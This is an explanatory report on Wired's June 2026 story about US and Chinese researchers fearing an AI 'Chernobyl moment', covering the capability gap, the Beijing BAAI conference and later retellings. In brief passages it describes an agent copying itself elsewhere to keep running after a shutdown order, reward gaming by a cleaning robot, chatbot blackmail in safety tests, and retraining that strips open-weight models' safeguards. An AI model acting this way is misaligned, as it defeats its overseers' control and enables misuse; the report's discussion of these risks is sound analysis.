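# Wired's June 2026 report that Chinese and US researchers fear an AI "Chernobyl moment"

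## The US and Chinese AI race in mid-2026

In late June 2026, Wired reported from a conference in Beijing that AI researchers in China and the United States fear a "Chernobyl moment". The phrase refers to the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, which many people blame for the later decline of nuclear energy. For AI, it means a disaster that does great harm and destroys public trust in the technology for a long time. These researchers' views are especially relevant because nearly all of the most capable AI models come from their two countries.

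Most of those models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text. By 2026 they could also write software, analyse documents and work through problems in science. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model can lose that status within a year. An AI agent is a model that takes actions by itself to finish a task. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent with a goal and access to a computer can run code, visit websites and fill in forms, using the result of each step in the next. An agent's mistake can therefore do direct damage, such as deleting a database, rather than only producing a wrong answer.

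A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, although some are too large to run on an ordinary computer. The weights of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, take up 1.51 terabytes according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, but several hosting companies will run the model for a fee. A company can patch a closed model after somebody finds a way around its safeguards, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out, but it cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

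AI could cause a disaster through misuse or through loss of control. Misuse means people using AI to do harm. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped. A criminal who did the same would be misusing the model, which would be doing what its user asked. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop them. For example, an agent could copy itself from a company's servers to machines elsewhere and keep working after the company orders it to shut down. Restricting who may use a model guards against misuse but does much less about loss of control, which could happen to a careful and well-meaning user.

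### The leading companies and the gap between them

In June 2026 the American leaders were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese field was more crowded, with Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and the internet giant Alibaba all producing strong models. One common yardstick is the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines ten tests. Half of the weight goes to three tests of agents at work, on professional tasks, at a computer's command line and in customer service for a bank. These are the scores from 16 June, with Z.ai's result from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026):

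| Model | Company | Country | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | US | closed | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | US | closed | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | US | closed | 55 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | open | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | US | closed | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | open | 44 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | China | open | 44 |
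| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | China | open | 43 |

Fable 5 was offline that day because of a US government order, so the best available model was Opus 4.8. It led GLM-5.2 by five points, down from a twelve-point lead over the best open-weight models before GLM-5.2 came out.

Points on an index are hard to interpret, so several groups prefer to measure how long ago the best American models were as capable as the best Chinese models are now. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does this with a method used to mark exams. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each test question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. This chance is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability increases.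 Fitting these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests puts every model on a single scale, and the trend lines for the two countries then show the lag. Each 200 points on that scale triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than ten times as high.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own technical report suggested about two. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. On one mathematics contest, the Chinese model scored 97% against 100% for GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% against 78% on CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks a model to translate software into another programming language, and 32% against 71% on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI is part of the US government and so has a stake in the comparison,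 but it committed to its list of tests before seeing results, and others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model towards public questions and the model may have seen some of them in training.

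Other estimates from around the same time are lower. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch AI's capabilities index and found an average lag of four months since January. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a four-month lag when it tested GLM-5.2 on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. Bloomberg Intelligence compared benchmark scores instead of dates and put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

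These estimates suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months. Whether it was shrinking is less clear than that summer's headlines suggested. AISI had put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind in 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tasks, but Edwards and Emberson's estimate of four months was slightly more than the three that Epoch AI had reported in October 2025. In a separate comparison by country, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months and always by at least four. The United States also had more funding. Caixin Global (2026), covering Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported $285.9 billion of private investment in the US and 50 American models to 30 Chinese.

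The other big difference in the table is that the leading American companies kept their best models' weights private, while the leading Chinese companies mostly published theirs. There were exceptions. OpenAI and Google had published the weights of smaller models, gpt-oss and Gemma, and Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a paid service. But the division was nearly complete among the top-ranked models. The lag is therefore also roughly how long a dangerous skill stays behind a company's safeguards. On AISI's cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. By the middle of June, anybody with the hardware could run a model of that standard and remove any restrictions it had.

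Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top tier of AI models in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the Artificial Analysis scores cited in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). American companies have since moved ahead again, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December.

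### Is China racing to superhuman AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as able as a person across the board. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is the stage after it, when AI would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, though people use the two terms loosely. The "race" to such systems differs from ordinary competition over products because of the idea that AI able to do the work of AI researchers would help build its own successor, which would build the next one faster still, until a lead of a few months became one that no rival could close. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. If such an advantage is possible, coming second would be a catastrophe, and delaying for the sake of safety appears to help the other side.

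The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, traces how this belief took hold in Washington and came to justify export controls, which are government rules on what goods, software or services may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The essay criticizes the belief, warning that neither government could be sure how close the other was and that one of them might attack data centres rather than wait to find out. It also argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military.

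Whether China is in this race at all is disputed. In a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology in late 2025, the technology analyst Selina Xu and Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that its government mostly wants to apply AI across the economy. Their main evidence was the AI Plus plan, a national strategy for putting AI into manufacturing, health care, science and public administration, in which AGI does not appear. Sheehan added that Beijing tells local officials to subsidise applications that suit their area, which would be an odd instruction from a state in a hurry to build superintelligence. US export controls also keep China short of advanced chips. A government that wanted a crash programme would concentrate its scarce chips in one place, but China's was encouraging hospitals and factories to use them.

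Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, gave a similar account in *Chinese AI*, an autumn 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He described a research community more interested in practical uses than in dates for AGI. The host added that China had recently declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the US government allowed their sale, and argued that a country racing as hard as it could would surely take every chip it could get. This argument seems weak. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit within earlier American limits, and a government might turn it down to push its companies towards Chinese chips. That would be as consistent with preparing for a long race as with not racing.

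There is also evidence on the other side, some of it from Sheehan. DeepSeek's founder believes in AGI and thinks, much as the heads of the American companies do, that computing power will matter a lot in reaching it. Tristan Harris, the podcast's host, noted that the Chinese authorities had started tracking DeepSeek employees' passports, as a state might do with nuclear scientists. Sheehan would not rule out a secret project that slowly stockpiles chips in a bunker in western China. Xu thought that the number of smuggled chips it would need could hardly escape the notice of intelligence agencies or Nvidia. That is reasonable, but it depends on how many chips such a project would need, which nobody knows.

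The public evidence favours Xu and Sheehan on the Chinese government, which directed money and instructions to applications. That evidence is from 2025, however, and Xu herself said that the thinking of China's top leaders is hard to know. The answer is more mixed for the companies. At least one important founder shares Silicon Valley's ambitions, and a company that does not share them can still train a model a few months behind those of companies that do. Motive may matter less to the risk of a Chernobyl moment than the debate implies. A race is a reason to cut corners, but putting AI agents into factories, hospitals and government offices can also lead to accidents, whether or not anybody involved is thinking about superintelligence.

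### Events of June 2026

- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks first, about five points ahead of any other company's best model. It is the same underlying model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards.
- **12 June:** The US Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who work for Anthropic. Anthropic switches both models off for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reports.
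- **16 June:** Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, three days after giving its paying subscribers access.
- **Late June:** Wired publishes its report from the Beijing conference.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifts the controls after Anthropic agrees to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access to Fable 5 returns from 1 July.

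## What Wired reported and who said it

Wired published its article in late June 2026, within two weeks of the conference. Listings carried the headline by 24 June, although people often give the date as 26 June. This account relies on other outlets' reports of the article and on the pages of the people and institutions involved, not on the article itself. *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"* (Landymore, 2026), published by the technology site Futurism, quotes the American contribution in English. The Chinese contributions come from *Эксперты предупреждают о новой Чернобыльской катастрофе* (Kaduk, 2026), a Russian-language article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus that retells the Futurism piece. Their gist is probably right, but the exact words may have changed in translation.

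### The conference in Beijing

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute founded in 2018, holds a large conference every June. The eighth opened on 12 June 2026 at the Zhongguancun International Innovation Center and ran for two days. BAAI's press release, carried by the financial site Barchart (2026), put attendance at more than 10,000 people on site and more than 5 million online. Liu Sitong (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, counted 25 seminars and 200 talks and discussions, with more than 200 experts and 40 company founders and executives taking part. Most of the big Chinese names were there, along with people from Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT. BAAI has released more than 200 open models, with over a billion downloads by its count, so it has a stake in the debate over whether open release is dangerous.

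Safety was on the programme but was not a main theme. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, said in its closing report, *2026智源大会闭幕* (2026), that the two main themes were agents and world models (AI systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves). The organisers had increased the forums on agents from one to three, and held three more on world models and robots. The press release lists AI safety fourth among the topics, between robots and education. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) led its report with BAAI's new world model and mentioned safety last.

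The opening speeches struck a similar balance. Qianlong's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026) reports that Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, wanted AI to become the city's next trillion-yuan industry. He also called safety governance a basic guarantee of the industry's development and promised open cooperation and joint handling of risks. His speech was mostly about growth and covered safety only briefly, but it does show that talking about AI risk at this event took no particular courage.

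This differs somewhat from the account in Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), a Polish article that cites Wired directly. In it, Malwina Kuśmierek writes that the dangers of increasingly advanced models were one of the conference's main subjects. Both descriptions could be fair, because there were 25 seminars in two days, and someone who went to the security sessions would have had a different impression from someone who went to watch the robots play table tennis. But a reader who knew the event only through the Chernobyl story would probably picture a gathering of worried people, although most of the programme was about building things.

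### What the main speakers said about safety

Both keynote speakers had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern public-key cryptography, came in person and spoke about security. According to HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026), he argued for formal methods and for stronger confinement of AI agents. Formal methods prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input, not just the inputs somebody tested. Confinement limits what an agent can reach, so that an agent that books meetings cannot open the payroll database, whether it tries to on its own or because someone tricked it.

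Andrew Barto spoke by video link about reinforcement learning, the field he helped to found, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. He expected it to be central to autonomous, self-improving AI. He also warned against specifying the wrong reward. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up could earn more by tipping its bin onto the floor and picking the rubbish up again.

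Both warnings involve the difficulty of stating what a system should do, since a proof is only as good as its specification and a learning system is only as good as its reward. Nobody knows how to write down in full how an agent should behave in an office or a hospital. This is a serious problem that bears on both misuse and loss of control, but Diffie and Barto treated it as something for engineers to work on. Diffie was cheerful about the longer run. In a conversation with a BAAI security researcher, he predicted that machines would be doing everything by 2050 or sooner, and that people and AI would come to understand each other better.

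The most alarming statement in the Chinese coverage came from Huang Tiejun, who chairs the board of BAAI, the host. He closed the forum on AI and neuroscience in Beijing by going over a scale of AI development that he had first presented in 2024. At Level 0, which he considers past, AI understands less than people do and the main risk is misuse. At Level 1, which he places in the present, AI has superhuman understanding. At Level 2, which he expects around 2035, AI also surpasses people physically and they can no longer physically control it. At Level 4, AI becomes self-aware and humans may become an inferior species.

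It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because Huang runs an institute that builds the technology and presents the scale as a timetable for progress as much as a list of dangers. The panel on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems, discussed AI that improves itself, which many safety researchers regard as the most likely way to lose control. According to the press release, the participants agreed that self-improvement could speed up future advances, though such a favorable account is to be expected in a press release. Still, the people on stage seem to have been comfortable treating self-improvement as both a danger and a goal, depending on the setting.

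### Casper and the Chernobyl phrase

The phrase "Chernobyl moment" comes from Stephen Casper, a computer scientist whom the coverage places at MIT. He took part in the conference remotely, according to Spider's Web, and made the remark in an interview with Wired. He called AI a global technology with global benefits and harms, and said its new capabilities tend to spread eventually. He added that people in the field now agree almost unanimously that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment".

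Casper was saying that a disaster would be unwelcome and that nearly everyone in the field thinks so, not that one is likely or that nearly everyone expects one. Almost everyone probably does agree with him, but only because the claim is so weak. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million could agree with it, and so could a chief executive who thinks the whole subject is overblown but worries about what an accident would do to the share price.

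Casper also did not say what event he had in mind. Landymore and Kuśmierek both note that he did not elaborate on the analogy. They explain it as a fear of both a catastrophe and a lasting loss of public trust in AI. That is the natural reading and how most people use the phrase, but neither writer quotes Casper on public trust.

His other work suggests a second reading. On his page for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he offers a project on predicting and preventing AI incidents, giving as the reason that progress in AI politics tends to be "very incident-driven". By saying that AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment, he might have meant that governments, which tend to act after something has gone wrong, shouldn't wait for a disaster this time. The remark would then be more a plea to act early than a fear for the industry's reputation. The two readings are compatible, and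 one sentence isn't enough to tell which he meant, or whether he meant both.

Casper was well placed to talk about the spread of capabilities. In April 2026, the University of Maryland introduced him as a doctoral student in his final semester at MIT, which explains the label in the coverage. He has since become an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, and he writes for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by scientists from many countries. Much of his research concerns safeguards for open-weight models. In a talk called *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), he reported finding about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that had been deliberately retrained to remove their safeguards. Carefully selecting training data can make a model about ten times more resistant to such tampering. Even so, he said, the best methods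 withstand a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at most, which is very little work for anyone who knows how to do it.

He does not oppose openness, however. The full title of that talk calls open-weight models wonderful, terrible and inevitable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that managing the risks will take more openness about research, methods and testing, as well as weights. This puts his remark to Wired in context. If dangerous capabilities will reach everybody within months, as the lag between closed and open models suggests, no company or country can keep itself safe through its own caution alone, and cooperation looks more practical.

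### Lin Yun and the unnamed source

Lin Yun of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese researcher named in the coverage, expected AI to give hackers the advantage in the near future. Lin also thought that AI could strengthen defences, and that this would require countries to cooperate. Lin said governments will find it easier to agree on common safety principles if they understand the risks in a similar way, and that they should look for areas where sharing information would reduce the danger.

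There is good reason to expect attackers to gain first. An attacker needs to find only one hole and can use it the same day. A defender has to find the hole, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and then wait for everyone to install it. AI helps both sides find holes and write code faster, but it does much less to shorten the wait for installation, when attackers can still use the hole. In the Firefox test described earlier, a Chinese model took advantage of this delay by building attacks from repairs that users did not yet have. Lin's forecast is therefore plausible. It is also fairly modest, because Lin predicted a bad period that defenders could shorten, rather than a catastrophe that changes how the world feels about AI.

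This is very probably the researcher who publishes in English as Yun Lin. The bibliography site dblp gives the same Chinese name and university, and the research subject fits. Lin, like Casper, was speaking about a familiar subject. On the conference site Researchr, Lin describes working on AI agent security, misinformation and programming with agents, and is listed as associate professor and deputy head of the computer science department. Lin's page at Shanghai Jiao Tong University includes a 2023 paper on detecting phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords.

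According to Kaduk, the other Chinese source, an unnamed person at a Chinese AI company, said that security problems were one reason advanced Chinese models are no longer released openly. Taken literally, that was false, because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, then the top-ranked Chinese model, between the conference and the article. The source more likely meant that companies were holding back some of their best models, as Alibaba had with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and the qualification was lost between the interview and the Russian text.

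Even the milder version is difficult to assess. A company that stops giving away its best model can charge for it, and citing security makes the company look better than citing revenue. The source said only that security was one reason, so revenue could be another. Without a name or a company, nobody can check whether the source took part in such decisions or only heard about them.

People from two Chinese companies did discuss the same worry on the record a few months later, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November. Guangming Online's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”* (2026) quotes Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, who said that closed models also carry security risks but that open release can increase them. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, agreed. Besides the fact that a published model cannot be recalled, he pointed out that it lacks the outer protection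 a company can put around a paid service, and that other developers may get around its built-in safeguards.

These statements support the unnamed source's account of the worry but weaken the account of the remedy. Gao said that colleagues at DeepSeek were addressing the problem by analysing their models and limiting some abilities of the open ones, which is a way to keep publishing them. At the same event, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argued that AI can become widespread only through open source. Chinese companies may have been retreating from open release for security reasons, but two of the most important were not saying so publicly.

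### What interviews at one conference can show

In the available coverage, the Chernobyl comparison comes from the American side, and the Chinese remarks are mostly about cybersecurity. The two concerns overlap, because a cyberattack that shut down hospitals or a power grid for long enough could become a Chernobyl moment. But the statement that "researchers in China and the United States fear a Chernobyl moment" combines one man's phrase with other people's more specific worries. None of the reported Chinese remarks mentions a collapse of public trust.

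Named researchers at respected universities in both countries told an American magazine that AI could do serious harm and that their countries should cooperate to prevent it. Even one such statement from a Chinese researcher refutes the idea that no Chinese expert worries about AI, or that none will say so to foreigners. Huang's speech supports the same conclusion, and it is better evidence in one respect, because he was addressing his own institute's conference without being prompted by a reporter.

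Interviews cannot show how common the concern is. If only one in twenty of the conference's 200 speakers feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, that would still be ten people, more than enough for a magazine article, and a reporter interested in the subject would soon find them. The article would read much the same if nineteen in twenty feared one. Reporters are right to look for people with something to say about their subject, but this makes the number of worried people in an article almost useless for estimating how many others are worried.

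The choice of interviewees matters as well as the number. Casper studies safeguards and incidents, and Lin studies the security of agents. Researchers tend to think their own subject is important, and they also know more about it than other people do. Their concern might therefore be better informed than average or simply greater than average, and readers cannot tell which from an interview. Someone who asked the robotics companies at the same conference might have heard mostly about batteries and shortages of training data.

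Lin's call for countries to understand risks in the same way and agree on common principles is close to what Beijing's mayor had said at the opening about open cooperation and joint handling of risks. The view is sensible and Lin may well hold it, but a Chinese academic takes little risk in expressing it to a foreign reporter, so it reveals less about private opinion than a remark that departed from the official line would. Researchers who worry about something more politically awkward, such as an accident at a Chinese company or in a Chinese military system, would also have had good reason to talk about hackers instead, so their silence about such accidents doesn't show that they are unconcerned.

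## How the report was retold

Most people who heard about Wired's article probably heard about it secondhand. The earliest retelling found so far is Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), an item in the news site's daily newsletter on 25 June. Landymore's article for Futurism followed on 30 June, Kaduk's for Focus about ten hours later, and Kuśmierek's for Spider's Web on 3 July. In July the Canadian politician Charlie Angus opened his newsletter essay *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence* with the story. Feedbagel's *Chinese researchers warn of 'Chernobyl moment' in unregulated AI arms race* is an undated, apparently automatic summary of his essay.

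| Date | Retelling | Who is afraid | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Semafor | "Experts" | Cybersecurity risks that could be catastrophic for both superpowers |
| 30 June | Landymore | "Top AI researchers" in the US and China | A mass casualty event, or worse, that turns the world against AI |
| 1 July | Kaduk | American and Chinese researchers | A global catastrophe after which the world will never be the same |
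| 3 July | Spider's Web | Researchers on both sides of the Pacific | A catastrophe and a lasting loss of public trust |
| July | Angus | Chinese researchers | A "Chernobyl" moment in the race to superhuman intelligence |
| Undated | Feedbagel | Chinese researchers | An unregulated global arms race |

Within weeks, a remark by an MIT researcher was being reported as a warning from researchers in China. All six pieces come from the same few interviews, so together they are no better evidence of how worried researchers are than Wired's article alone.

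### Semafor and Futurism

Semafor's item is mostly about expansion at DeepSeek, which hoped to at least double the size of every department, and Zhipu, which planned to spend the proceeds of a share listing on developing AGI. The Wired interviews take up two sentences at the end, as a reason to worry about this growth. Semafor calls Casper "an MIT scientist" and puts his phrase straight after a warning about cybersecurity, so a reader would naturally take a Chernobyl moment to mean an enormous cyberattack. Lin had talked about hackers, but Casper hadn't said what sort of event he meant.

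Semafor also left out the first half of Casper's sentence, in which he called this "one thing that almost everyone in AI can agree on right now". Without that half, the remark sounds like one scientist's warning rather than, as he implied, a rare point of agreement in the field.

Futurism ran the most alarming headline of the group, describing "top AI researchers" as terrified of "a mass casualty event, or worse, that turns the world against AI forever". The words "Impending Disaster" appear above the headline, and a picture of a skull appears below it. Landymore's quotes from Casper are much milder. In them, Casper doesn't mention deaths, describe himself or anyone else as afraid, or indicate when a disaster might happen. The headline's reference to the world turning against AI does at least fit the usual meaning of "Chernobyl moment".

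The article itself is calmer. Landymore writes in the first sentence that researchers from both countries are calling for global cooperation, which fairly describes what Casper and Lin did, though he adds that they fear "an unimaginable catastrophe". He admits that Casper "didn't elaborate" on the analogy, but then writes that it is "clear" the fear includes lasting damage to AI's reputation. That is a reasonable guess, but it isn't clear without further explanation from Casper.

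Landymore even expresses some scepticism further down. He refers to "AI doomsaying" and writes that AI companies have helped to stoke the alarm about hacking. His example is Anthropic, which announced its Claude Mythos model but held it back, "purportedly" because it could easily break into every major operating system and web browser. Editors often write the headlines, so the contrast in tone may not be Landymore's doing. Still, far more people see a headline than reach the sixth paragraph. In its one-line summary for search engines, Futurism wrote that the industry was possibly "speeding towards" a Chernobyl moment, which is not much milder than the headline.

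Futurism had used the comparison before. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, online by March 2026, retold reporting by The Economist that the heads of AI companies worried about a catastrophe that would make AI "publicly toxic". Landymore later gave Casper's remark a very similar meaning, perhaps because he assumed that Casper was using the phrase in the same way. But Casper may have been asking governments not to wait for a disaster, rather than worrying, as a chief executive would, about losing a business.

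Futurism and Spider's Web both link to Wired's article, and the link contains the words "arms race" and "cooperation" but not "Chernobyl". This is weak evidence that the article was mainly about cooperation between the two countries, and that Casper's phrase became the focus only when others retold the story.

### The Ukrainian and Polish versions

Kaduk's version of the Futurism article includes the remarks by Lin and the unnamed company source, and makes many small changes, most of which make the danger sound greater. Casper spoke of "global benefits, global harms", which is about how far AI's effects spread. Kaduk's paraphrase is that AI can bring a great deal of benefit and a great deal of harm, which is about how large the effects are. It also leaves out Casper's point that new capabilities eventually spread.

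Kaduk changed Landymore's guess more seriously. Landymore had written that a disaster could irreversibly damage AI's public image. Kaduk mentions that Chernobyl changed many people's minds about nuclear energy and that some countries are giving it up. But when he applies the analogy to AI, he writes of a global catastrophe after which the world will never be the same, and he ends the sentence with "researchers believe". He turned Landymore's interpretation of one man's remark into a larger claim and attributed it to a group of experts. He also dropped the word "purportedly", presenting Anthropic's stated reason for withholding Mythos as fact.

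The headline on Kaduk's page is fairly restrained: AI researchers fear a catastrophe that will change the world. The title shown in browser tabs and search results is stronger, and translates as "Experts warn of a new Chernobyl catastrophe, and AI will be the cause". None of the experts had predicted this. Readers of a Ukrainian magazine could even take the title literally, as a forecast that AI will cause an accident at a nuclear power station.

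Kuśmierek's article for Spider's Web has the most information about the conference. It lists Diffie and Barto among the participants just before the Chernobyl remark, so readers might think they shared the fear. Their reported comments were about engineering problems.

Kuśmierek's Polish paraphrase made Casper's wording firmer. He had said that AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment, while she wrote that AI must not live to see one. (The Polish phrase is also the usual idiom for "can't wait for", which is certainly not what she meant.) Her opening paragraph attributes the comparison to experts from both countries, but she quotes only Casper making it. Her explanation of the analogy matches Landymore's. She may have read Futurism's article as well as Wired's, or the two writers may have reached the obvious interpretation separately.

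Kuśmierek then tells readers that the scenarios participants consider most likely include something quite different from the AI rebellions in films, and that the greatest worries concern cybersecurity. This fits what Lin said. Kuśmierek's version is probably the best guide to the mood of the interviews, though its headline, "They fear an AI catastrophe", is not much calmer than the others.

### Angus and the driver in the fog

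Angus summarizes Wired's report in one sentence, saying that Chinese researchers are increasingly concerned about a "Chernobyl" moment in the race to create superhuman intelligence. The sentence leaves out Casper, who supplied the phrase, and the Americans in general. "Increasingly" implies a trend, which interviews at a single conference cannot establish. The sentence also replaces hacking with the race to superhuman intelligence as the source of the danger.

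The Chernobyl comparison came from the American side, but a short retelling could easily attribute it to the Chinese researchers. The conference was in Beijing, and a Chinese institute organised it. American researchers had been warning about AI for years, so Chinese concern was the surprising part of the story and the part most likely to be kept in a one-sentence summary.

Angus then quotes "one Chinese researcher", who compared the situation to "driving faster and faster" on a narrowing road in thickening fog. Angus does not say who the researcher was, where they worked or on what occasion they said it. Searches for the line in English and Chinese lead only to his essay and its summary. The line is not among the remarks by two possible speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, collected in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Both are Chinese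 experts on AI governance who took part in a discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders at the end of April. Xue told that audience that the idea of a US-China AI race was an "inaccurate narrative", so it would be odd for him to have also described the two countries as speeding through fog.

The quotation may come from the Wired article, because Angus gives it just after mentioning that article. It may also be a translation, in which case a search for the exact words would miss the original. Driving metaphors are common in Chinese discussions of AI, so the imagery does little to identify the source. Guangming Online's report from Wuzhen had seat belts in its title, and the title of China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) uses driving imagery to make nearly the opposite point. Until somebody identifies the speaker, the line is weak evidence of what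 any Chinese researcher thinks. It also describes going too fast without being able to see, which would fit a fear of many small accidents as well as a fear of one disaster that changes public opinion.

Angus relies on an unnamed source, so readers have to trust him, but he is not careful enough with other facts to deserve much benefit of the doubt. He makes two mistakes, neither important in itself. He misquotes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he describes the American ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without mentioning that the government had lifted it on 30 June.

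In the rest of the essay, Angus makes a general case against the AI industry, with examples ranging from blackmail by chatbots in safety tests to lawsuits by bereaved families. When he returns to what he calls "the Chernobyl scenario", his examples are war games in which AI models chose to use nuclear weapons, and warnings that AI could cause human extinction. This stretches the comparison too far. Chernobyl was an accident that nearly everyone survived, and its effect on nuclear power depended on how the public reacted, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to lose trust in AI.

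Angus's last sentence, however, is closer to one possible meaning of Casper's remark than anything in Futurism. In it, he asks why anyone would hope that a Chernobyl event would be needed "to bring us to our senses". Landymore thinks part of the harm of a Chernobyl moment is that it could stifle AI development. Angus would presumably welcome a slowdown, but he objects to needing a disaster to get one.

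Two comments below the essay, neither of which mentions China or Chernobyl, give a small indication of how readers took it. One commenter hopes the authorities will act because the rich men behind AI won't. The other, a grandparent whose grandson is studying programming, is glad that he is also good at woodwork.

Feedbagel's summary opens with Chinese researchers raising the alarm and making the Chernobyl comparison themselves, whereas Angus had told his readers that the concern came from a report in Wired. Someone who read only the summary would seem to have direct evidence that Chinese scientists fear a Chernobyl moment.

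### Other responses

There seem to have been few other responses. No public reply from Casper, Lin or any other participant is known, nor is any Chinese news article answering Wired or any rebuttal by a sceptic. Some may exist, especially on Chinese social media, which outside search engines cover poorly. The closest to a sceptical response is Landymore's own comment about AI companies stoking the alarm.

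The discussion with Sanders two months earlier drew much more attention. Pekingnology lists a Washington Post editorial that called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, a Fox News report that he was "cozying up" to Chinese officials, and a post by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. These critics attacked cooperation with China more than the claim that AI is dangerous. They could have said much the same about the Wired interviews, which attracted less attention, probably because there was no famous senator to attack.

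Chinese state media discussed AI risk and rivalry in September, in response to a new American debate about whether to slow AI down. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported for the Global Times that Chinese experts thought anxiety about China was distorting Washington's priorities. The article argued that winning a race would not remove the shared risks. Lin had also wanted cooperation, but in the reported remarks did not blame either country for the lack of it. Nine days later, China Daily published a commentary replying to Silicon Valley leaders who had called for a slower pace. Neither piece was responding to Wired, and Geoffrey Hinton apparently wasn't either when he used the Chernobyl comparison in November.

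If Chinese outlets did ignore the story, the Chernobyl comparison was probably not the reason, because a scholar at a Communist Party institution had already used it. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance"), Weng Chunlu (2025) proposed safety rules that take an AI "Chernobyl accident" as their starting point. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, which trains senior officials. He argued that existing research on AI safety concentrates on processes and their results, and neglects the people responsible and the effects on the future.

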